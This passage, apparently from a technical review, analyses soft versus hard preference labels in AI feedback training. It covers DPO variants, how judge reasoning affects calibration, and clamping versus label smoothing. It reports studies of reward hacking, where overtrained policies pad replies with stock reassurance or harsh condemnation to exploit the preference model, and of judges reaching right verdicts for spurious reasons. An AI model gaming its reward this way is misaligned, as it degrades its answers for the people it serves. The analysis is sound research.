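The paper describes the hard labels only as zeros and ones, so it is unclear whether they were sampled from the judge's probabilities or rounded. If they were sampled, soft and hard labels had the same expected optimum and differed only in noise. If they were rounded, which is more usual, close calls had the same targets as clear cases.

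The reinforcement learning settings are another possible explanation. Bai and colleagues used the same settings for every run, so larger margins from hard labels would have pushed the policy harder. This could have brought on the harshness and stock phrases of overtraining sooner. Hard labels may also have given harmlessness too much weight relative to the human-labelled helpfulness data. Either effect would favour soft labels regardless of how well calibrated they were.

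In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) partially replicated the labelling step with LLaMA-7B, a small pretrained model, using the same 16 principles but no worked examples. With soft labels, the preference model had very weak preferences. On average, it gave the human-preferred response a probability of 0.49 on harmlessness and 0.51 on helpfulness. The researchers therefore also tried hard labels.

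Yang and colleagues compared each of the two policies with a third policy rather than with each other. They trained the third policy by their own method, which deliberately generates a better and a worse response, so it needs no judge. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on AI labels to this third policy, in about 1,000 comparisons per task.

| Task | Soft labels | Hard labels |
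|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 15.2% | 14.7% |
| Helpfulness | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Story outlines | 21.5% | 28.7% |

Only the story-outline difference is clearly larger than chance, and it favours hard labels. Yang and colleagues chose $\beta$ for their main runs by trying values from 0.001 to 0.032. If they did the same for the hard-label runs, the tuning would have hidden differences in overall scale. A more basic problem is that the soft-label preference model agreed with human choices on only 35.6 percent of harmlessness pairs. When a feedback model picks the wrong response that often, soft labels mainly weaken its errors.

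Soft labels can also improve a reward model in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes reward models that learned both which option won and how strong each preference was. In a controlled test with synthetic labels and small networks, these models were barely more accurate than ordinary Bradley-Terry models, and most differences were within the margin of error. Yet reinforcement learning worked better with them, possibly because their rewards more closely reflected how much better one option was than the other.

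*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar pattern for classifiers that detect hate speech. Soft labels did not significantly improve performance on posts that divided human annotators. But when the classifier confused hateful with merely offensive posts, its average confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.65 with soft labels. A preference model whose errors have smaller margins gives the policy less reward for exploiting those errors.

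### Soft labels in direct preference optimization

Most other comparisons use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate preference model. It inverts the formula for the optimal policy, so that the policy's own probabilities define the margin:

$$m = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$$

The loss is the same cross-entropy, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and a label of 0.6, it is again lowest when the odds of A over B have grown 58-fold. With a hard label, the odds grow without limit.

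Furuta and colleagues (2024) tested soft labels in this setting in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. They computed each label from the token probabilities of a large PaLM 2 model, averaged over both orders of the responses. On existing datasets, most labels were between 0.95 and 1, so soft and hard labels differed little. They therefore built new pairs with more close calls, and rounded the soft labels to make the hard ones.

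They also tried a third method that uses the label as a weight instead of a target. Its loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl((2q-1)\,m\bigr)$$

where A is the likelier winner. A pair with a label of 0.5 has no effect on the policy. For any label above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as it does for a hard label, but the push is weaker for less confident labels.

The table shows how often each trained policy beat responses from the large PaLM 2 model. The Plasma Plan task is to list the steps of an everyday activity, such as going to see a film. Its "skewed" version leaves out all pairs with labels of 0.8 or more.

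| Task | Hard labels | Soft labels as targets | Soft labels as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Soft targets did worse than rounded labels on four of these five tasks, and the gap was largest where close calls were common. This is the opposite of what Bai and colleagues reported. Furuta and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between fitting preferences and writing text. They generated responses at a temperature of 0, so the policy always wrote its most likely token. A policy can match every 60-to-40 split and still have a poor response as its most likely one.

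Their other results support this explanation. When they used the trained policies to predict which response in a pair was better, the policies trained on soft targets had the best average accuracy. The policy trained on hard labels predicted 94 percent of pairs correctly when the responses resembled its training data, but only 62 percent when they came from GPT-4. Soft targets therefore improved preference prediction but made text generation worse. Constitutional AI uses separate models for these two tasks and trains only the preference model on soft labels, so the poor results for text generation may not carry over. The same large PaLM 2 model provided the labels and judged the final responses, which could favour policies that push its preferences to extremes.

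The two ways of using soft labels also treat a label of 0.5 differently. As a target, it pulls the margin towards zero, which is right if the responses are equally good. If the judge couldn't tell which response was better, or if the 0.5 only reflects a position bias averaged over both orders, it is safer to use the label as a weight, which doesn't change the margin.

Kim, Seo and colleagues got better results with soft targets. They computed each label as $\sigma(\gamma \times \text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference between two quality ratings, and tuned the scale $\gamma$ on held-out pairs. The table compares versions of Google's Gemma on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the responses from 1 to 10.

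| Model and source of ratings | Before preference training | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GPT-4 ratings | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, GPT-4 ratings | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Soft labels barely helped with AI ratings but helped a lot with noisy votes from Reddit users. On the Reddit data, hard labels made the larger model worse than it was before preference training. The 7B models trained on GPT-4's ratings scored 75.6 percent with soft labels and 73.0 percent with hard labels at predicting the better response on RewardBench, but hard labels did better on the safety questions, at 73.7 percent to 71.1 percent.

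The tuned scale may help explain why soft targets did better here than in Furuta and colleagues' study, which used the judge's probabilities unchanged. Tuning $\gamma$ works like fitting a temperature, so it can correct labels that are too weak or too strong. The datasets and models also differed, so the comparison can't show whether tuning caused the improvement.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) allows for errors in the soft label. During training, the method replaces $q$ with the least favourable value within a distance of $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. With $\rho = 0.04$, if the policy already favours A, a label of 0.6 becomes 0.50 and a label of 0.95 becomes 0.91. The method therefore discourages confidence mainly on close calls. The paper reports that it handles noisy preferences better than existing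 forms of DPO. But it barely changes labels near 0 or 1 and leaves hard labels unchanged, so it offers little protection against an overconfident judge.

Many developers still train only on which response won. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference strength from human raters, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO with new comparisons collected during training, uses GPT-5 judges that can only name the winner as 0 or 1.

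Some of these pipelines filter out close calls first. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used a judge to compare 382 pairs in both orders, kept the 307 pairs on which its verdicts agreed, and treated each as a plain win. In the first round, a small model trained with DPO on 89 such pairs had an 83 percent win rate on new prompts, counting ties as half, though the test had only 24 comparisons. This filter works like a crude version of Furuta and colleagues' weighting, with a weight of 0 for inconsistent verdicts and 1 for all others. It removes pairs whose verdict depends on the order, but a judge that consistently prefers a slightly better response still produces a hard label.

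## Reasoning before the verdict

Having the feedback model write out its reasoning before it chooses can make the labels nearly hard, even if the developer doesn't round them. Bai and colleagues observed this in the chain-of-thought variant of constitutional AI.

### The step-by-step prompt

This variant replaces the pretrained feedback model with a helpful model trained by RLHF. It presents the multiple-choice question as a message from a person to an assistant, and begins the assistant's reply with "Let's think step-by-step". The model then writes its reasoning, followed by its choice of (A) or (B). Several handwritten examples come before the question, each with a conversation, a principle, two responses and completed reasoning.

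Reasoning before the verdict significantly improved the larger models' ability to pick the better response on the 438 test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Generating five chains of reasoning per question and averaging the resulting probabilities gave a further small gain. Bai and colleagues show the size of these gains only in a chart.

With labels clamped to a moderate range, the policy trained on verdicts the judge gave after reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on verdicts given without reasoning.

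### Where the uncertainty goes

Without reasoning, the feedback model predicts the letter from the conversation, the principle and the two responses, and both letters are plausible if the responses are close. With reasoning, the text before the letter usually contains a sentence such as "so response (B) is less harmful". The letter then only repeats that conclusion, so its probability is close to 1 even when the responses are close.

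When the model reasons before its verdict, its uncertainty appears as variation in the reasoning from one attempt to the next. On a close pair, the reasoning might favor A in six of ten attempts and B in the other four. Each attempt ends with a high probability on one letter, so a label taken from a single attempt doesn't show this split.

The model can state its choice at the very start of its explanation. In the published examples from Lee and colleagues' study at Google, the explanation typically opens with "Summary 2 is better" or "Summary 1 is better" and then gives reasons. The first few words resolve the uncertainty, so the reasons that follow justify a choice the model has already made.

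The probability a developer wants is an average over all the reasoning the model could have written. If $x$ is the prompt and $c$ is a chain of reasoning, it is

$$q = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, c)$$

Bai and colleagues noted that they couldn't get soft labels in this variant without generating several chains per label. A single chain gives only one of the terms $P(A \mid x, c)$. When every chain ends in a clear choice, each term is close to 0 or 1, and $q$ is essentially the share of chains that choose A. The label from a single randomly generated chain is therefore almost a random draw that gives A with probability $q$. Such labels have the right average, so training on them gives the preference model the same expected margin as training on the soft label, but with more noise.

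This holds only if the model samples its reasoning at a temperature of 1. Many developers instead use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token. This produces the same chain every time, so $q$ can't be estimated by repeating the question. Across many similar close pairs, greedy chains may consistently favour the same kind of response, which would make their labels behave more like rounded labels than sampled ones.

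With several random chains, the developer averages the probabilities. Suppose five chains give these results:

| Chain | Probability of A after the reasoning | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 3.48 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.79 | 1.33 |
| Average of the margins, converted back | 0.93 | 2.53 |

The average of 0.79 is almost the same as the vote share of four out of five. Averaging the margins, which removes a constant position bonus, is the wrong choice here because the formula for $q$ averages probabilities, and the size of each margin mostly reflects how plainly the text named its winner. Five chains still give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.22 if the true value of $q$ is 0.6.

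Even an exact value of $q$ measures only how often the model chooses A after reasoning. It can differ from the probability the same model gives to A without reasoning, and neither has to match how often A is better.

### How reasoning narrows the distribution

Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi measured this narrowing in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which is specialised for judging. They used 2,985 response pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous.

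The researchers tested each judge in three formats: scoring one response at a time from 1 to 9, scoring both responses in one prompt, and naming the better response. In the last two formats, they presented each pair in both orders. They ran every format with and without a request for a short explanation before the verdict, and generated the explanations by greedy decoding.

They then compared two ways of reading the judge's answer. The *mode* is the most likely answer, which is what a developer sees in the written text. The *mean* is the average of all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, each a combination of judge, format, test category and reasoning setting.

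Much of the mean score's advantage over the most likely score comes from ties. When GPT-4o scored responses separately without reasoning, its most likely scores were equal on 17 percent of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the mean picked the better response 72 percent of the time. For Llama, 35 percent of pairs were tied, and the mean was right on 69 percent of them. When the most likely scores weren't tied, the two methods were about equally accurate.

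Suppose a judge gives response X a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives response Y a 7 with probability 0.8 and a 6 with probability 0.2. The most likely score is 7 for both, but X has the higher mean, 7.4 to 6.8.

Reasoning removes much of the information that the mean uses. For a choice between two options, the standard deviation of the judge's distribution is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. The table shows the average standard deviation when the judges named the better response. The last two columns convert each average into the label that would produce it if every pair had the same label.

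| Judge and test | Spread without reasoning | Spread with reasoning | Equivalent label without reasoning | Equivalent label with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.996 | above 0.999 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.114 | 0.012 | 0.987 | above 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.318 | 0.215 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.331 | 0.186 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

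GPT-4o was already very confident without reasoning, so leaving out the explanation doesn't by itself produce moderate labels. But the small spread in its answers without reasoning was useful, because on MT-Bench pairs with several human votes, a wider spread went with more disagreement among the raters. In a version of the task that also allowed ties, the correlation was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it. Llama's choices showed no such correlation with or without reasoning.

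Reasoning also made position bias more extreme. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, swapping the responses changed the probability by about 0.09 on average with or without reasoning, but the mean squared change was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. When the mean change and the mean squared change are nearly equal, almost every change must be close to 0 or 1. So with reasoning, the swap completely reversed the verdict on about 8 percent of pairs and barely affected the rest. Without reasoning, more of the change came from partial shifts.

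### When reasoning still helps

In the two scoring formats, judges using the mean did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. The results were different when judges named the better response. The table shows accuracy in percent, using the mean. The last column is for judges that scored both responses in the same prompt.

| Judge and test | Choice with reasoning | Choice without reasoning | Two scores without reasoning |
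|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 87.3 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 74.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 80.0 | 76.5 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, RewardBench | 63.9 | 59.1 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 73.5 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, RewardBench | 69.7 | 48.8 | 70.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, MT-Bench | 75.4 | 33.4 | 80.9 |

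All three small models chose better after reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that small models find it hard to compare two responses at once, and that the gain from reasoning outweighs the information lost from the model's distribution. On one test, Prometheus scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its gain may reflect trouble with the shorter prompt.

Reasoning can make a judge more accurate but its soft labels worse. On MT-Bench, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.9 to 87.3 percent, but also raised its mean squared error against the average human vote from 0.101 to 0.136. The accuracy figure covers only pairs on which the raters were unanimous. The error also covers pairs on which they disagreed, where a confident label is wrong whichever response it favours. A developer who keeps only the winner might therefore prefer GPT-4o with reasoning, while one who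 trains on soft labels might prefer it without. For Llama, reasoning improved both measures.

Wang, Zhang and Choi got these results with one reasoning prompt per format and one greedy chain per question. Their finding that reasoning narrows the distribution applies to single chains, and averaging over several, which they didn't try, might restore some of the spread. They also didn't train a policy on the labels.

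### Sampling several chains in Google's study

Lee and colleagues tried averaging. In their procedure, they first ask the model to explain which of two summaries is better. They then append its explanation and "Preferred Summary=" to the prompt, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2".

With a single greedy chain, reasoning changed agreement with human choices by these amounts, in percentage points:

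| Preamble | Worked examples | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Detailed | 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Detailed | 1 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Detailed | 2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −2.4 |

Reasoning before the verdict improved accuracy on summarization slightly in every comparison. On harmlessness, the task for which constitutional AI uses AI labels, it helped only when the prompt had the short preamble. The most accurate harmlessness prompt used two worked examples and no reasoning.

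The researchers then generated 16 chains of reasoning per prompt for summarization and averaged the resulting probabilities. Agreement fell from 78.0 percent with one greedy chain to 76.2 percent at a temperature of 0.3, 75.1 at 0.5, 74.0 at 0.7 and 72.8 at 1. The researchers suspect that random generation produces worse reasoning.

One of their examples fits this explanation. A Reddit user has adopted kittens that turn out to have the parasite Giardia, and only the first of the two summaries names it. The judge chooses the first summary when its reasoning is decoded greedily. When the reasoning is sampled at a temperature of 1, the judge chooses the second, partly because that summary supposedly includes the diagnosis.

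Averaging 16 chains instead of 4 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points. If the loss came from chance differences between chains, averaging more of them should have reduced it, so the average verdict itself must have become less accurate.

Bai and colleagues found a small gain from averaging five chains, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies may have used different baselines. Lee and colleagues compared the average with a greedy chain, while Bai and colleagues don't say how they generated their single chain. If they sampled it at random, averaging would help by removing noise. An average of random chains could be more accurate than one random chain but less accurate than a greedy chain. The models and tasks also differed.

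Lee and colleagues rounded the averaged labels before comparing them with human choices, so the fall to 72.8 percent is a fall in accuracy and doesn't show that the labels became less calibrated. Suppose the greedy labels put 0.99 on the chosen response and are right 78 percent of the time, while the averaged labels put 0.728 on it and are right 72.8 percent of the time. The averaged labels would be less accurate but better as probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.198 against 0.216 (lower is better). Real averaged labels would vary from pair to pair and might do better or worse. Lee and colleagues report no calibration figures for either kind.

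Their comparison of two trained policies doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. The policy that people preferred 59 percent of the time was trained on labels made with both reasoning and the detailed preamble, and the preamble alone produced 1.3 of the 1.9 points gained in label agreement. The two policies won 67 and 63 percent of comparisons against the model they both started from, a smaller difference than the direct comparison suggests.

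The preferred policy had the less accurate preference model, so Lee and colleagues conclude that a preference model's accuracy may not show how useful it is for reinforcement learning. Overconfident labels could also have contributed to the lower accuracy, since a preference model pushed towards large margins can overfit, but the study did not test this.

### Judges with built-in reasoning

The models in these studies wrote short explanations because a prompt asked for them. PaLM 2's averaged 61 tokens. Many newer models have a "thinking" mode that produces much longer reasoning. The case for reasoning before the verdict is stronger with these models.

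*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking on and off. Each model saw every pair of responses in both orders. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking off, with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
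| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

Reasoning before the verdict raised the judge's average accuracy by 10.5 points for less than twice the computation, while seven worked examples raised it by only 4.5 points for about eight times the computation. With reasoning, consistency when the responses swapped places also rose from 83 to 91 percent, and resistance to padding in the worse response rose from 74 to 83 percent.

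Most of the gain from thinking came in difficult chat, mathematics and code, where a judge can find an error by working through the answer. In the safety category, written rubrics helped much more than thinking did. The rubrics define a proper refusal and penalise both harmful content and needless refusals. For harmlessness labels, stating the standard precisely may therefore matter more than letting the judge reason. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right less than half the time on difficult chat and safety, even with thinking on.

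Jayarao and colleagues measured the accuracy of the judges' verdicts but not the probabilities assigned to them. A judge can become 10 points more accurate and still give almost every verdict a probability near 1.

A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this *spurious correctness* in *R-Align*. In their example, a person describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. *R-Align* measures how often this happens by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, then checking whether the judge's explanation gives the same essential reason. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences.

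| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction version | 72.8% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat version | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% |

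Thinking usually improved the reasons more than the verdicts, with DeepSeek as the exception. Because Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and did the checking, judges whose arguments resemble Gemini's may have had an advantage.

The quality of a judge's reasons may affect a policy trained with it, since a policy rewarded for bullet points learns to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues used two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train policies from the same starting model. The judges were within one point of each other on three accuracy tests, but on HelpSteer3, 40 percent of Qwen's correct verdicts had the wrong reason, compared with 59 percent of RRM's. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on other tests the policy trained with Qwen kept improving while the one trained with RRM got much worse. The judges differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that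 bad reasons caused the decline.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter judge that writes out its evaluations. It beat a 235-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and ignore style. But training a policy against this judge displaced some of the policy's other abilities. The researchers recovered 81 percent of the loss through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

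### Recovering graded labels

A developer who wants both the accuracy of reasoning and a graded label can use reasoning only for the pairs that need it. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model answer each question several times without long reasoning, using varied sampling settings. If at least 80 percent of the answers agree, the model returns the common answer. Otherwise it writes several long chains of reasoning, and a separate small model scores them and picks the best. About 58 percent of their test questions needed no long reasoning.

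This method is meant to save computation, but its first step also produces a vote share that could serve as a soft label. The second step discards the vote share. If ten short answers split six to four, the model reasons at length and returns the verdict of a single chain, so the close calls, for which a soft label is most useful, get a hard label. A developer could instead average the verdicts of the long chains, perhaps weighting each by its score.

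A judge can also write a score for each response without reasoning first. In the earlier table, every small model was more accurate on both tests when it did this than when it reasoned and then named a winner. Wang, Zhang and Choi think writing the two scores itself works as a reasoning step.

A developer can turn two score distributions into a label by adding half the probability of a tie to the probability that X's score is higher. In the example with scores of 6, 7 and 8, X's score is higher with probability 0.52 and the scores are tied with probability 0.48, so the label is 0.76. This calculation treats the two scores as independent, which is reasonable if the judge scored the responses separately.

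Scores can also keep more of their spread than verdicts do after reasoning, because the judge may name the winner in its explanation without fixing the exact score. On RewardBench, reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's verdicts by 97 percent, but the spread of its scores for two responses by only 36 percent. Llama's scores, by contrast, lost more of their spread than its verdicts did, 49 percent compared with 32 percent.

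In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that the mean of a judge's score distribution usually matches human ratings better than its most likely score. They then pooled the distributions of six small judges, using weights that vary by example. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge. The improvement over the best single judge could be due to chance.

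Pooling preserves disagreement between judges, but the paper's formula also sharpens the result. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities and divides by 0.7, so if every judge gives A a probability of 0.8, the pooled probability is 0.88. This hardly matters for ranking responses, the use tested in the paper, but it would make soft labels more confident than any of the judges.

A more direct approach is to train the judge to report how reliable its verdict is. The usual reward for training a reasoning judge is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the judge's confidence. Lai and colleagues also require correct reasons for a reward of 1, but their reward doesn't depend on confidence either.

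The squared penalty that Li and colleagues used in *Judging with Confidence* could supply the missing term. Suppose the judge reasons, names a winner and then writes a probability $p$ that this verdict is right. Let $v$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if not, and let the reward be

$$R = v - (p - v)^2$$

If the verdict is right with probability $s$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = s^2 - (p - s)^2$$

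The second term is zero only when $p = s$, so the judge gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with $s$, so choosing the likelier winner also raises the reward. A judge that is right 70 percent of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 0.7, and 0.40 if it states 1.

Once the judge's reasoning names a winner, the letter that follows is predictable. The stated probability can still be moderate, even after a one-sided argument, because naming a winner doesn't determine how often such verdicts are right. The meaning of this probability depends on the training data. If $v$ records whether one randomly chosen rater agrees with the verdict, the judge learns to output the share of raters who agree.

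## Clamping probabilities to a moderate range

Bai and colleagues dealt with the near-certain labels that reasoning produces in a cheaper way than sampling many chains or training a judge to report its reliability. They moved every label outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, the operation is

$$\text{clamp}(q) = \min\bigl(\max(q,\;0.4),\;0.6\bigr)$$

Clamping labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 changes a label of 0.999 to 0.6 and a label of 0.002 to 0.4, and leaves a label of 0.55 unchanged. The target margin then can't exceed 0.41 in either direction. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 would allow margins of up to 1.39.

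Bai and colleagues found that, for labels made with reasoning, clamping to 20–80 percent slightly improved the results and clamping to 40–60 percent improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. They report that without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

### Harsh replies and stock reassurance

The paper's examples of over-training suggest what "extreme" might mean. In one, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The policy answers by rejecting the idea as false and deeply harmful, but then adds that it is normal to wonder about this, that the user is "valued and worthy exactly as you are", and that it is there to listen. Other over-trained policies put phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their replies to hostile prompts, or are too harsh with the user.

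Bai and colleagues call this *Goodharting*, after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. Presumably the preference model gave higher scores to condemnation and warmth because they often distinguished the better response in a pair, and the policy learned to add them everywhere.

Overconfident labels could make this worse. Suppose a reassuring sentence makes a response slightly better, but the judge's reasoning leads to a label of 0.99. The preference model then learns a margin of up to 4.60 for a small improvement, and the policy gains a lot of reward by adding the sentence even where it doesn't fit. With a clamped label, the margin is at most 0.41, so the penalty for drifting from the starting policy offsets the gain much sooner. Bai and colleagues didn't test this explanation or say which kind of label produced their examples.

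### What the runs compared

As with soft labels, Bai and colleagues describe the effect of clamping only qualitatively. They report no range narrower than 40–60 percent, so the best range could be narrower. The improvement must stop before the range shrinks to 50 percent, because that would leave no harmlessness reward.

Their main results include one policy trained on unclamped labels without reasoning and one trained on clamped labels with reasoning. The second also used a different feedback model and prompt, so any difference between the policies could come from any of these changes. To isolate the effect of clamping, one could clamp the labels made without reasoning, or compare clamped labels with labels averaged over several chains of reasoning, but they report neither test.

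The comparison between the two ranges is cleaner, since both used labels made with reasoning. But every run had the same reinforcement learning settings, so a narrower range also meant a weaker harmlessness reward relative to the penalty for drift. A developer might have got a similar result by leaving the labels alone and raising $\beta$, the weight of that penalty. The two changes aren't quite equivalent, because raising $\beta$ also weakens the helpfulness reward, which came from human labels that Bai and colleagues didn't clamp.

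### Clamping, label smoothing and temperature

*Label smoothing* is an older way to moderate labels. It assumes that each label is wrong with some probability $\varepsilon$ and mixes the label with its opposite accordingly:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ this becomes $0.4 + 0.2q$, which has the same end points as clamping to 40–60 percent. The table compares both with temperature scaling at a temperature of 2.5, which largely corrected the calibration of an RLHF-trained model in 2022. Target margins are in brackets.

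| Raw label | Clamped to 0.4–0.6 | Smoothed, 0.4 + 0.2q | Temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (0.20) | 0.55 (0.20) | 0.51 (0.04) | 0.52 (0.08) |
| 0.70 (0.85) | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.54 (0.16) | 0.58 (0.34) |
| 0.97 (3.48) | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.594 (0.38) | 0.80 (1.39) |
| 0.999 (6.91) | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.94 (2.76) |

Clamping leaves probabilities near 0.5 unchanged and moves any probability outside the allowed range to the nearest limit, so all labels beyond the same limit become identical. Smoothing keeps the labels in order but moves close calls almost to 0.5. Temperature scaling also keeps the order, but it doesn't cap the probabilities, so the most confident labels still produce large margins.

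Whether clamping or a higher temperature suits a set of labels depends on whether the differences between the labels are meaningful. When a feedback model answers without reasoning, 0.70 may reflect a fairly close call and 0.97 a clear one, and clamping discards that distinction. When the model reasons first, the difference between 0.97 and 0.999 mostly reflects how plainly its reasoning stated which response was better. A temperature high enough to turn 0.999 into 0.6 (about 17) would turn 0.97 into 0.55, putting the second label half as far from 0.5 as the first for no good reason, whereas clamping would give both pairs the same label.

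Clamping hard labels to 40–60 percent is the same as smoothing them with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Bai and colleagues clamped labels that were nearly hard, so they were in effect training as if the judge were wrong 40 percent of the time.

### Whether clamping repairs calibration

Bai and colleagues introduce clamping right after noting that labels made with reasoning are poorly calibrated, which might suggest that it fixes the calibration. For a reasonably good judge, it replaces overconfidence with underconfidence. Take the labeler from the first section that gives 0.99 to every verdict and is right 80 percent of the time:

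| Label for every verdict | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, unclamped | 0.19 | 0.196 |
| 0.80, clamped to 20–80 percent | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.60, clamped to 40–60 percent | 0.20 | 0.200 |

The wider range happens to calibrate this labeler perfectly, while the narrower one leaves its calibration slightly worse than it was before clamping. Yet Bai and colleagues got better policies from the narrower range. If their judge was right about 80 percent of the time, the benefit must have come at least partly from something other than calibration, such as a weaker reward or less damage from wrong labels.

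However, 0.6 fits better than 0.8 under the cross-entropy loss if the judge is right less than about 71 percent of the time. Many training pairs were probably close calls, on which human raters often disagree, so 0.6 might have been close to the probability that a randomly chosen rater would agree with the judge. Bai and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy on the training pairs, so this remains possible.

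The effect of wrong labels depends on how the preference model learns from them. Suppose the labeler's errors are random and the preference model can't learn which labels are wrong. In pairs where A is truly better, the average unclamped label for A is $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.794$, which gives a margin of 1.35. That is very close to the 1.39 justified by 80 percent accuracy, so averaging has already corrected the overconfidence. Clamping lowers the average label to 0.56 and the margin to 0.24, which is far too small.

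If the preference model instead memorizes individual labels, it learns a margin of 4.60 in the wrong direction from each wrong verdict, and clamping reduces that margin to 0.41. Clamping therefore limits the harm from memorized errors, but it weakens the reward where errors would have averaged out.

### How much of the judge's uncertainty survives

Although clamping turns nearly every label made with reasoning into 0.4 or 0.6, it doesn't erase the difference between close and clear calls across many pairs. Suppose the judge chooses A in a share $p$ of its randomly sampled chains. A single chain then gives a clamped label of 0.6 with probability $p$ and 0.4 otherwise, so the average is

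$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

This is the smoothed version of $p$. A preference model that averages over similar pairs therefore still receives graded information, in a compressed form:

| Share of chains that choose A | Margin without clamping | Average clamped label | Margin with clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
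| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
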